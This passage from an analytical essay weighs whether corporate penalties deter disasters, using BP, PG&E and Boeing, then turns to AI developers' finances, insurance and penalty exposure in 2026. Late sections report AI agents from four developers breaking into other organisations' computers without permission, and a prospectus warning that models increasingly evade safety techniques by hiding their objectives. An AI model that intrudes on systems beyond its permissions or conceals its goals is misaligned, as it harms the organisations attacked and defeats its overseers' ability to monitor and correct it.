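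In May 2025, the department's Criminal Division went further by promising not to prosecute companies that met its conditions for self-reporting. Previously, meeting them had created only a presumption that it would decline to prosecute. The division also told prosecutors to use monitors more sparingly, generally limit agreements to three years, and consider ending existing agreements early. If the research on monitors is right, some companies may go back to breaking rules sooner.

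Foreign bribery enforcement also narrowed. President Trump paused new investigations in February 2025, and that June the Justice Department directed prosecutors to focus on cases with a stronger connection to American interests, such as bribery that helps drug cartels or takes business from American companies. The March 2026 policy then extended the Criminal Division's approach to almost the whole department.

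A company that qualifies can therefore expect to pay no fine. This should encourage reporting, but it could also weaken deterrence against the original offense. Polinsky and Shavell showed that a company will report itself if the fine for doing so is slightly below what it would expect to pay by staying silent, so removing the fine weakens deterrence more than necessary. A company might even pay a bribe, wait to see whether anyone notices, and report itself only if a whistleblower seems likely to come forward first.

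The policy makes more sense if the reports lead to prison for guilty managers, because then the people who decide to commit the crime can't count on the company's deal to protect them. For that to happen, prosecutors would have to charge individuals much more often than they did before 2015, judging by Garrett's figures.

In dangerous industries, the most useful company reports would come before anyone is hurt. Inspectors would learn of an explosion anyway, but they may not know that a company has been falsifying safety tests. Under the current policy, a company that admits the falsification early has a better chance of avoiding prosecution than one that waits until people have died.

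## Disasters at BP, PG&E and Boeing

The repeat offences in those studies were mostly bribery, price-fixing and false accounting, which seldom kill anyone directly. Failures at the oil company BP, the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and the aircraft maker Boeing did kill people. All three companies faced penalties and then had another serious failure. BP pleaded guilty after its first disaster, a jury convicted PG&E, and Boeing reached a deal with prosecutors, so the cases also allow a rough comparison of these outcomes.

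### BP: a refinery, then a well

On March 23, 2005, a cloud of hydrocarbon vapour exploded at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas. The explosion killed 15 contract workers in temporary trailers about 150 feet from the stack that had released the vapour, and injured more than 170 other people. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Prosecution of Environmental Crimes by the Environment and Natural Resources Division* (2007), BP admitted that operators had regularly skipped a required procedure with their supervisors' knowledge, and that it had kept putting trailers near such stacks although it knew the stacks had released liquid before.

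In October 2007, the BP subsidiary that ran the refinery agreed to plead guilty, pay a $50 million fine and serve three years' probation. Victims wanted a fine of up to $3.2 billion, roughly triple the refinery's profit in the year before the blast, according to ABA Journal's *BP Pleads Guilty in Texas Refinery Explosion That Killed 15*, so the $50 million fine equaled about 17 days of the refinery's profit. By March 2010, BP had also paid over $2 billion to settle civil claims, according to Insurance Journal's *BP Products to Pay $50M for Illegal Emissions at Texas City Refinery* (2011).

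The guilty plea was part of a package that The American Lawyer's *Big Suits* (2008) puts at $373 million. On the same day, BP's Alaskan subsidiary agreed to plead guilty over pipeline leaks, and another part of the group signed a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) over fraud in the propane market. BP's new chief executive, Tony Hayward, was restructuring the company to improve its safety record.

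Two years later, inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) returned to Texas City. BP had agreed with OSHA in 2005 to find and correct the refinery's hazards. It had made many changes but broken several of the agreement's most important terms, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *BP to pay $50.6 million to resolve US Labor Department litigation* (2010). The inspectors also found 439 new violations they classed as wilful.

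On April 20, 2010, BP lost control of its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The resulting explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 men, and more than three million barrels of oil escaped over nearly three months. At the time, BP's refining and Alaskan subsidiaries were still on criminal probation, and the propane DPA was still in force.

BP's shares lost more than half their value in about two months, and Hayward left that October. In January 2013, the subsidiary responsible for the well pleaded guilty to 14 counts, including 11 of manslaughter. The sentence was $4 billion, five years' probation, two monitors and an independent auditor, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*. When BP agreed to the plea, Ausick (2012) noted in *BP Slapped with Massive Fine and Pleads Guilty to 11 Felony Counts* that only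 $1.256 billion of the money was a criminal fine. Most of the rest went to restoring the Gulf coast.

BP then reached a $20.8 billion civil settlement in October 2015. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP*, $5.5 billion was a penalty and most of the rest was compensation, payable over many years. In early 2018, BP put the total cost of the disaster at about $65 billion.

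BP paid without going bankrupt, so the judgment-proof problem can't explain why it took too little care. If the company had faced a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $65 billion loss, removing that risk would have been worth $65 million a year to its shareholders. But BP's plan for the well described a serious spill as unlikely, and a company won't spend much to avoid a loss it doesn't expect.

Prosecutors had little success against individuals. Insurance Journal (2016) reports that they charged only four BP employees, and nobody in the onshore chain of command for the well. David Rainey, the most senior of the four, was acquitted of playing down the size of the spill. A jury convicted Kurt Mix, an engineer, of mishandling evidence, but the trial judge threw out the verdict, and Mix later pleaded guilty to a minor charge.

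The other two, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, had supervised the well from the rig. BP's guilty plea to manslaughter rested on their negligence, but courts threw out some of the manslaughter charges against them and prosecutors dropped the rest. A jury cleared Kaluza of a pollution offence in less than two hours, and Vidrine got ten months' probation for the same offence. Kaluza's lawyer had told the jury that BP's man on the rig didn't know that several safety devices weren't working, and that one had gone four years without maintenance. If that is true, prosecutors pursued the people with the least control over the rig's condition.

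BP's own count of its most serious leaks and fires fell by more than half between 2011 and 2015. BP also sold many sites in those years, including the Texas City refinery, and a company can improve its average safety record by selling its most dangerous plants. In September 2022, a fire at a refinery that BP ran near Toledo, Ohio, killed two brothers who worked there. OSHA proposed a penalty of $156,250.

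### PG&E: convicted and supervised

PG&E supplies electricity and gas to about 16 million people. A jury first convicted it in 1997 over a fire that had burned a dozen homes (Los Angeles Times, 2020). On September 9, 2010, one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 houses.

Most of the financial penalty came from California's utilities regulator, which in April 2015 ordered PG&E's shareholders to bear $1.6 billion in fines, refunds and safety work, slightly more than the company's profit for 2014. In August 2016, a federal jury convicted PG&E of five breaches of pipeline safety law and of obstructing the accident investigation. Prosecutors had planned to seek a fine of up to $562 million, twice what they said PG&E had saved by breaking the rules. They dropped that plan while the jury was deliberating, so the judge could fine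 the company only $3 million. He also gave it five years' probation with an independent monitor. Prosecutors charged no individuals.

Less than two years into that probation, on November 8, 2018, a worn hook broke on a PG&E transmission line that was almost a century old. The falling line threw sparks onto dry grass and started the Camp Fire. The fire destroyed nearly 14,000 homes in the Paradise area and killed 85 people.

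PG&E's shares lost more than 80% of their value by mid-January 2019. The chief executive resigned, and the company filed for bankruptcy, facing about $30 billion in possible claims from this and earlier fires. It eventually agreed to a $13.5 billion trust for fire victims and paid half of that in its own shares, so the victims' compensation depended partly on PG&E's share price.

In June 2020, PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. KQED reports that the $3.48 million fine was the legal maximum. That is about $41,000 for each count of manslaughter. The outgoing chief executive promised in court that PG&E would never again put profits ahead of safety. Three months later, a tree fell on a PG&E line and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people.

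PG&E's record after its conviction casts doubt on the view, often held by critics of deferred prosecution, that a conviction would do more good. A jury found the company guilty, and it served the longest probation the law allows, under a monitor and an unusually active judge, William Alsup, who at one point barred it from paying dividends until it caught up on tree trimming. When the probation ended in January 2022, Alsup called PG&E "a continuing menace to California" and wrote that it had set at least 31 wildfires in five years, killing 113 people.

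The PG&E case is strong evidence against the idea that a conviction alone is enough. It is weaker evidence on whether convictions work better than DPAs, because this conviction came with such a small fine. PG&E also had less to fear from a conviction than Arthur Andersen did, because its customers couldn't switch to another electricity network and California couldn't simply let it close.

California law makes a utility pay for property that its equipment burns, even if the utility wasn't careless. This liability should have made PG&E more careful, but utilities could ask the regulator to let them recover such costs from customers. In November 2017, a year before the Camp Fire, the regulator refused such a request from San Diego Gas & Electric. Until then, PG&E's managers could hope that customers would pay for a large fire.

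PG&E's conduct does seem to have improved eventually. It began cutting off power in dangerous winds, and from 2021 it set lines in risky areas to switch off within a tenth of a second of touching a branch. By its own figures, its equipment started about two-thirds fewer fires in those areas in 2022 than in an average year from 2018 to 2020, though weather also affects the number of fires. The wind shutoffs left more than two million people without electricity in October 2019, and most of them got no compensation.

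Several things could have caused the change, including the bankruptcy and the tighter oversight that PG&E accepted in March 2020. Accepting it removed a major obstacle to leaving bankruptcy, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. The new rules set out six steps of increasing supervision, ending with the loss of PG&E's licence. The regulator put PG&E on the first step in April 2021 for neglecting trees near its most dangerous lines, and took it off in December 2022. The threat of further steps was more specific than the threat in the criminal sentence, and PG&E could remove it only by doing the work it had neglected.

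### Boeing: a deal, a breach and another deal

Boeing's 737 MAX, which airlines began flying in 2017, had a new automated system called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down. MCAS contributed to two crashes. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

In 2015 Boeing paid its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), $12 million to settle a group of safety and quality cases and promised to improve its internal checks. In 2021 the FAA collected another $5.4 million because Boeing had missed some of its improvement targets.

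The criminal case was about deception, not the aircraft's design. Prosecutors alleged that two Boeing employees helped the company avoid expensive pilot training by misleading the FAA about MCAS. The table gives a timeline of the case, with dates from the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* and from court rulings.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Boeing signs a three-year DPA and admits responsibility |
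| January 2024 | A panel blows out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-air, two days before the DPA's term ends |
| May 2024 | The Justice Department declares Boeing in breach of the DPA |
| July 2024 | Boeing agrees to plead guilty |
| December 2024 | Judge Reed O'Connor rejects the plea agreement |
| May 2025 | The department signs a non-prosecution agreement (NPA) instead |
| November 2025 | O'Connor dismisses the charge |
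| March 2026 | An appeals court upholds the dismissal |

The DPA cost Boeing over $2.5 billion. NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe* divides this into $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a fine of $243.6 million. The fine equalled what prosecutors calculated Boeing had saved on simulator training. Under Becker's formula, the penalty should instead match the harm, which was 346 deaths.

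Under the non-prosecution agreement (NPA), Boeing must pay a second fine of $243.6 million, provide $444.5 million for the families and spend $455 million on its own compliance, safety and quality, according to Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). Boeing had broken its deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) but was not convicted. Fortune (2025) notes that it may choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor, which the rejected plea agreement would have required.

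Prosecutors defended the NPA partly by arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing (WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026)). In March 2022, a jury in the same court had already acquitted Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX and the only person charged. But Boeing had admitted the facts in 2021 and agreed to plead guilty in 2024, so an acquittal looks less likely than prosecutors implied.

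O'Connor shared the families' doubts, writing that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". But he concluded that he had no authority to block it, much as Rakoff had to accept the Citigroup settlement. The Fifth Circuit appeals court then held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that it had no power to review whether the dismissal served the public. It also found the families' challenge to the original DPA moot, because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. The families' lawyer complains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called the challenge premature in 2023. The court refused to rehear the case in May 2026.

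Senior people at Boeing lost relatively little. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive at the time of the crashes, lost his job in December 2019 but left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. He later paid $1 million to settle the SEC's claims that he had misled investors, without admitting the claims. Directors settled a shareholder lawsuit over the crashes for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. A similar lawsuit over the Alaska Airlines accident failed in August 2026, Law360 reported in *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

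Jurors have awarded much more per death than the government's compensation funds provide. The two funds total $944.5 million, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*, or about $2.7 million per victim. A Romanian news report, *Decizie istorică în instanță*, lists three verdicts between November 2025 and August 2026, for $28.45 million, $49.5 million and $29 million. At the average of those figures, awards for all 346 deaths would total $12.3 billion, more than Boeing earned in 2018. However, most families settled privately, and the few who went to trial may have had unusually strong claims.

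### Less than a day's profit

The table compares each criminal penalty with a year's profit. PG&E and Boeing lost money in the years before their penalties for the Camp Fire and the 737 MAX, so for those penalties the table uses the last profitable year before the full cost of the disaster appeared.

| Disaster | Criminal penalty | Year's profit | Time to earn the penalty | Total cost to the company |
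|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City | $50 million | $20.8 billion (2007) | 21 hours | Over $2 billion |
| Deepwater Horizon | $4 billion | $11.6 billion (2012) | 4 months | About $65 billion |
| San Bruno | $3 million | $1.4 billion (2016) | 19 hours | Over $2 billion |
| Camp Fire | $3.5 million | $1.6 billion (2017) | 18 hours | About $25 billion, with other fires |
| 737 MAX crashes | $487 million in two fines | $10.5 billion (2018) | 17 days | Over $20 billion |

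Except in the Deepwater Horizon case, the criminal penalties were too small to affect any sensible decision about safety. The other costs, from compensation, repairs, cleanup and lost business, were large. A competitor should use the last column, rather than the fines, to decide how much to spend on safety.

Like the mortgage traders, managers at these companies seem more likely to have underestimated the danger than to have knowingly gambled, given how large the losses could be. But managers under pressure to cut costs may not have looked very hard at the risks.

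### Grounding the fleet

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. The Citizen's *32 Kenyan families to receive $2.7 million each* puts the cost of the crashes and the grounding at more than $20 billion. Spread evenly over those months, that is about $1 billion a month, so Boeing's first criminal fine equaled roughly one week of that cost.

A halt also gives a company a different incentive from a fine. Once Boeing had signed the DPA, it owed the $243.6 million whatever it did next. But each month without an approved fix for MCAS cost it more money, and the FAA lifted the grounding only after Boeing had made significant safety changes. The regulator didn't have to calculate the right penalty or prove that anyone had intended to deceive it.

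The FAA used a weaker version of this power after the Alaska Airlines accident. In January 2024, it barred Boeing from building more than 38 of the jets a month, and it kept that limit until October 2025, when it raised it to 42. The limit may have cost Boeing little, because quality problems and a strike kept production below 38 for much of that time. If it did hold back five aircraft a month, at around $50 million each, it delayed $250 million of revenue every month, slightly more than either criminal fine. In September 2025, the FAA proposed a fine of only $3.1 million for violations connected with the accident and other safety failings.

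Stopping a whole industry can work in a similar way. After Deepwater Horizon, the US government suspended most deepwater drilling in the Gulf for about five months, and then required companies to show that they could contain a blowout before getting new permits. Exxon, Chevron, Shell and ConocoPhillips had promised $1 billion for containment equipment that July. The suspension also idled the rigs of companies that had done nothing wrong.

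The main weakness of this power is that regulators are reluctant to use it before a disaster. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA warned pilots but let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months after that estimate. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did. Regulators also can't shut down a company such as PG&E without cutting power to hospitals and homes.

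### Fixing the last accident

New management did not prevent another serious accident at any of the three companies. Hayward was running BP when the Macondo well blew out, PG&E had changed its chief executive twice between San Bruno and the Camp Fire, and Muilenburg's successor was running Boeing when the panel came off the Alaska Airlines jet. A new chief executive inherits most of the old staff and the old equipment, and equipment such as PG&E's 97-year-old power line takes longer to replace than a chief executive.

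Another problem was that the court orders mostly dealt with the previous accident. Prosecutors can require a company to fix the failure they have proved, but the next failure is often somewhere else. BP's probation covered a refinery and Alaskan pipelines, and its next disaster was at an offshore well. PG&E was on probation for breaking gas pipeline rules when its power line started a fire. Boeing's DPA required a programme to prevent fraud, but included little to ensure that workers put the bolts back in a panel.

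This is a reason to want monitors with a broad remit, or regulators who inspect the whole business. It doesn't excuse BP for leaving hazards at Texas City itself that OSHA had identified and BP had agreed to fix. An inspection there found that BP still hadn't fixed them, despite the earlier penalty and its promise. OSHA then secured a more demanding agreement, which required at least $500 million of safety spending, regular inspections and quarterly reports.

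### The companies that did not have a second disaster

BP, PG&E and Boeing are well known because penalties failed to prevent disasters there. A company that reformed after its first penalty and then operated safely for 20 years would be much less well known.

Case studies of disasters can show how a penalty fails, but not how often it does. Suppose that 100 companies in dangerous industries each have a 2% chance of disaster every year, and that a penalty cuts this to 1%. Over ten years, about 10 of them will have a disaster, instead of about 18 without the penalty. Anyone who studies only those 10 will find 10 companies that the penalty failed to deter, and will miss the eight disasters that it prevented. Large companies are also overrepresented in case studies, as they were in Public Citizen's count of repeat offenders.

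Oil shipping is a more encouraging example. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which greatly increased shipowners' liability and made them prove that they could pay. Large tanker spills worldwide had already fallen from about 25 a year in the 1970s to nine in the 1980s, and they kept falling, to about eight a year in the 1990s, three in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. Liability probably helped, but the law also phased out single-hull tankers, and these figures don't show how much of the decline came from liability and how much from better ships.

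Exxon also changed after its spill, which cost it several billion dollars in cleanup, compensation and penalties. In the early 1990s it introduced a strict safety system across its whole business. In 2011 the national commission that investigated Deepwater Horizon presented this system as an example for other oil companies. The system didn't prevent every accident. In 2015 an explosion at Exxon's refinery in Torrance, California, threw a large piece of equipment close to a tank of highly toxic acid.

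In 2006, Exxon abandoned Blackbeard, a very deep well in the Gulf of Mexico, after spending close to $200 million on it, because its engineers thought the pressure was too dangerous. Some commentators mocked Exxon for giving up. A smaller company later took over the well and drilled deeper without a blowout. That doesn't show Exxon was wrong to stop, because even a well with a one-in-20 chance of disaster would usually turn out fine.

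## What AI developers stand to lose in 2026

AI developers have not caused a disaster on the scale of Deepwater Horizon or the Camp Fire. Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess what the largest AI start-ups would lose if they did, because these companies were private and didn't publish full accounts. On October 26, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and an amendment a week later describe the company's finances, obligations and owners, and the risks it thinks it faces.

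### Anthropic's money and its promises

Anthropic priced the shares at $83, and trading opened at $111.50 on November 19, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The shares fell as low as $73.85 within a week, but the German investor page *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) gives a closing price of $126 on December 4.

| Anthropic in late 2026 | $ billion |
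|---|---|
| Market value on December 4 | 1,660 |
| Cash and short-term investments on September 30 | 131.8 |
| Raised from new shares in November | about 105 |
| Promised for future purchases and leases | 895.4 |
| Part of that due within 12 months | 69.8 |
| Revenue from July to September | 17.0 |
| Operating loss from July to September | 0.6 |

Nearly all of the promised $895.4 billion is for computing power. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, the total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may owe under contracts with no fixed amount. According to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), the operating loss came mainly from renting $5 billion of computing power at short notice, which costs much more than booking it years ahead.

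The payments due within a year are slightly more than Anthropic would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate. It can easily cover them for now because, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes, it still has most of the $141 billion it had raised by June. But large fixed obligations make shares behave more like an option. If growth stalled and the shares lost most of their value, shareholders would have little left to lose from a gamble, such as releasing a model before its safety tests were finished.

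Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page prospectus describes risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. One is that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also reports the company's warning that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. The company says this may make it less able to measure whether the models behave as intended.

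### The safeguard at ten times the value

The $100 billion company in the earlier example refused to spend $2 billion a year to halve a 1% yearly chance of a $1,000 billion disaster. A company worth $1,000 billion, roughly Anthropic's value at its low point in November, might well spend the money. If the disaster would make its shares worthless, the safeguard would save shareholders an expected $5 billion a year, as much as it would save society. Shareholders would break even if they expected the disaster to destroy 40% of the company's value. BP's shares lost more than half their value in about two months, and PG&E's lost more than 80%.

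A high valuation can therefore give managers a reason to adopt a safeguard when liability law gave the smaller company none, but only if they expect a disaster to destroy the value of the shares. If they expect the company to survive and pay a settlement like the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors over pirated books, the safeguard is worth $7.5 million a year to them.

When a disaster could do far more harm than the company is worth, shareholders again have too little at stake to pay for the safeguard. Suppose the worst case is $10,000 billion of harm, less than half of one estimate for the 2008 crisis, and the safeguard costs $10 billion a year. Halving a 1% annual risk would save society an expected $50 billion a year. Shareholders in a company worth $1,660 billion would save at most $8.3 billion, less than the safeguard costs, so they would refuse to pay for it.

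Victims could collect only a fraction of what the shareholders lost. Most of Anthropic's market value comes from profits that investors hope it will make, and a disaster could destroy that value without leaving money to pay anyone. The cash it held in September and the money it raised in November come to about $237 billion, before any spending since. In a bankruptcy, suppliers with broken contracts would also claim some of it. If suppliers claimed $400 billion and victims $1,000 billion, with equal priority, each would recover about 17% of their claims, and victims would receive about $169 billion.

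The share price hardly matters in the worst outcome. Mowshowitz remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Someone who believes that already has a much stronger reason for caution than the risk of losing his fortune. If he goes ahead anyway, perhaps because he thinks others would build the technology less carefully, a larger fine is unlikely to stop him.

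### Votes without money at risk

Ordinary shareholders don't control Anthropic. Its seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust elects four of the seven directors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and neither the founders' special share nor the trust's carries a right to profits. The founders would lose control only if the number of them in the arrangement stayed below three for 90 days, and then only after a 450-day transition, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

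The founders could use these votes to buy a safeguard or take a risk that other shareholders would reject. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against the interests of people affected by its conduct. But under Delaware law, only shareholders, and not outsiders whom an AI accident might hurt, can sue the directors for failing to strike that balance.

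The founders also own ordinary shares, which they may have to hold for up to a year after the listing. Most other existing holders must wait up to 180 days, though other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, according to The Tech Portal. The limits are meant to stop a rush of sales from depressing the price. Someone who sells everything in 2028 loses nothing in a disaster in 2029. Bear Stearns and Lehman generally made executives wait five years, which still didn't keep their money at risk for long enough.

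### The price of falling behind

A $2 billion safeguard becomes easier to afford as a company grows, but the cost of a delay grows with the company. Suppose a $1,000 billion company can cut its chance of ruin by half a percentage point by holding back a model for three months, but would lose customers worth 2% of its value to rivals in that time. The delay would cost $20 billion and save an expected $5 billion, so shareholders would oppose it. They would also oppose it at a company worth $10 billion or $10,000 billion, because the cost and the benefit both rise in proportion to the company's value. A delay benefits shareholders financially only if the percentage-point drop in the chance of ruin is larger than the percentage of the company's value that the delay costs.

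If one developer holds back and another takes the same risk, the public may be hardly any safer. The leading developers are close enough for this to matter. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of the Chinese ones. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone, although it did delay a model about a month later.

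Customers may push AI developers to be more careful. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that ignores its limits can delete a customer's files as easily as a stranger's. Businesses therefore have a selfish reason to avoid developers whose agents misbehave, even though customers tend to overlook harm to outsiders. This pressure works best against faults that customers can notice before a catastrophe.

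### Insurance that hardly anyone sells

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. It adds that the market for insuring AI risks is new and that it may not find cover on reasonable terms, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks. That would cover 0.03% of a $1 trillion disaster. OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money for claims instead.

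The lack of insurance helps deterrence in one way, because an uninsured developer has its own money at stake. In Shavell's model, insurance makes a company careless if the insurer can't observe how much care the company takes, and insurers have little experience of judging whether an AI model is safe. But an uninsured developer also has no insurer to inspect its work, and its victims can collect only from the developer itself.

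Many companies that use AI may be losing insurance cover too. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some AI-specific policies cover only a named model doing a declared job. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most large AI models.

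### Character.AI runs out of money

Character.AI's victims have a much poorer company to sue than Anthropic's would. Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded it in 2021. In August 2024, Google rehired both men and paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and bought out its investors.

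Two months later, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot. Other families also sued. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead. That November, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats. In January 2026, the two companies agreed to settle several of the families' cases for undisclosed amounts.

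Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Lawsuits therefore probably contributed to the failure but don't fully explain it. The company also had to pay for computing whenever somebody sent a message, and it had lost its founders. It said it would keep running while it looked for a buyer, and that Disney would pay it $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property.

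That is less than 1% of what Google reportedly paid two years earlier. A bankruptcy filing pauses most lawsuits against the company, and people with injury claims are usually paid after lenders with collateral and the lawyers running the case. If, for example, $15 million were left for $150 million of valid claims, each claimant would get 10 cents on the dollar. Insurance could add to that. Families with a claim against Google are much better off, because Google can pay.

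Bankruptcy courts can sometimes recover money that left a company before it failed. The federal rule for transfers that left creditors short covers only the previous two years, and the Google deal was about two months too old. State laws often allow four years, but creditors would still have to show that the deal unfairly left the company unable to pay them. Nothing suggests that anyone timed the deal to avoid the lawsuits, but investors who took their money out in 2024 did much better than anyone with a claim in 2026.

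The lawsuits seem to have made chatbots safer for children. Besides Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats, OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the parents of a 16-year-old sued over his suicide. Both companies also faced pressure from politicians and the press, so liability may not be the only cause. The lawsuits also concerned harms that individual users had already suffered, which are much easier to bring to court than a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

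### Penalties that take minutes to earn

Several new laws punish developers for unsafe conduct even if nobody has been hurt. In theory, this is one way to deter a judgment-proof company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

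The table compares the maximum penalties with Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026. The European amounts use its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, because the European law bases fines on the previous year's revenue.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time for Anthropic to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
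| New York, later violations | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU, rules for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher | 18 hours |
| EU, banned uses of AI | 7% of worldwide revenue, or €35 million if higher | 42 hours |

The American penalties can add up over many violations, but each is small. In the earlier example, the $100 billion company would buy the safeguard only if the yearly fine exceeded $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

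The European penalties rise with a company's revenue. If Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter of 2026 only matched the previous quarter's, its revenue for the year would be about $50 billion, and a fine of 3% in 2027 could reach $1.5 billion. For a company growing this fast, a fine based on last year's revenue always lags behind current revenue. Fixed amounts shrink even faster relative to revenue. The $1.5 billion book settlement was more than Anthropic's entire revenue for the quarter in which it agreed to pay, but only about eight days' revenue a year later.

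The European Commission can also restrict a general-purpose model or have it withdrawn from the market. A developer may fear this more than any fine. Boeing lost far more from the grounding of the 737 MAX than from its criminal penalties. But regulators were reluctant to ground a popular aircraft after one crash, and the Commission may be equally reluctant to withdraw software that millions of people use at work.

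### Agents in other people's computers

In 2026, four large developers disclosed that their AI systems had entered other organisations' computers without permission. The table draws on KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

| Developer | Disclosed | What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 21 | Its AI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Hugging Face had detected an intrusion a week earlier |
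| Anthropic | July 30 | Claude had entered three organisations | Staff reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | August 5 | Its Muse model entered another company during testing by an outside firm | Meta blamed a wrong setting that gave the model internet access |
| Google | September 18 | Gemini had entered three companies in May | Google disclosed it after questions from the Wall Street Journal |

Most of these break-ins happened during tests of the models' hacking skills. The tests are useful, since a developer can't limit a dangerous ability that it hasn't measured. They also gave the public a warning, and the damage seems to have been small compared with that of a serious accident.

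They also suggest that a developer's chance of being caught is well below 100%. Google's case took about four months to become public. Anthropic found its own cases by searching, and a company that had not searched would have had less to disclose. Sometimes nobody can tell whose system was responsible. The research lab Transluce found that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. It said the attempts resembled earlier OpenAI activity but would not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

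As of early December 2026, prosecutors do not appear to have charged any developer over the break-ins, and no developer appears to have announced a settlement with the authorities. An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, so it typically obtains an order and can seek heavy penalties if the company violates it. Facebook, for example, accepted such an order over privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

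In September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies also signed an agreement with President Trump to police themselves. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The agreement is voluntary, so it is even weaker than a deferred prosecution agreement. It might still have some legal effect, because the FTC has long treated a company's broken public promises as deception.

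*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, accusing them of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. Suing before a disaster would solve the problem of bankrupt defendants, since the company can still pay for precautions. But American federal courts require an injury that has happened or is about to happen, which is hard to show for a catastrophe that may never happen.

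### When nobody meant to break in

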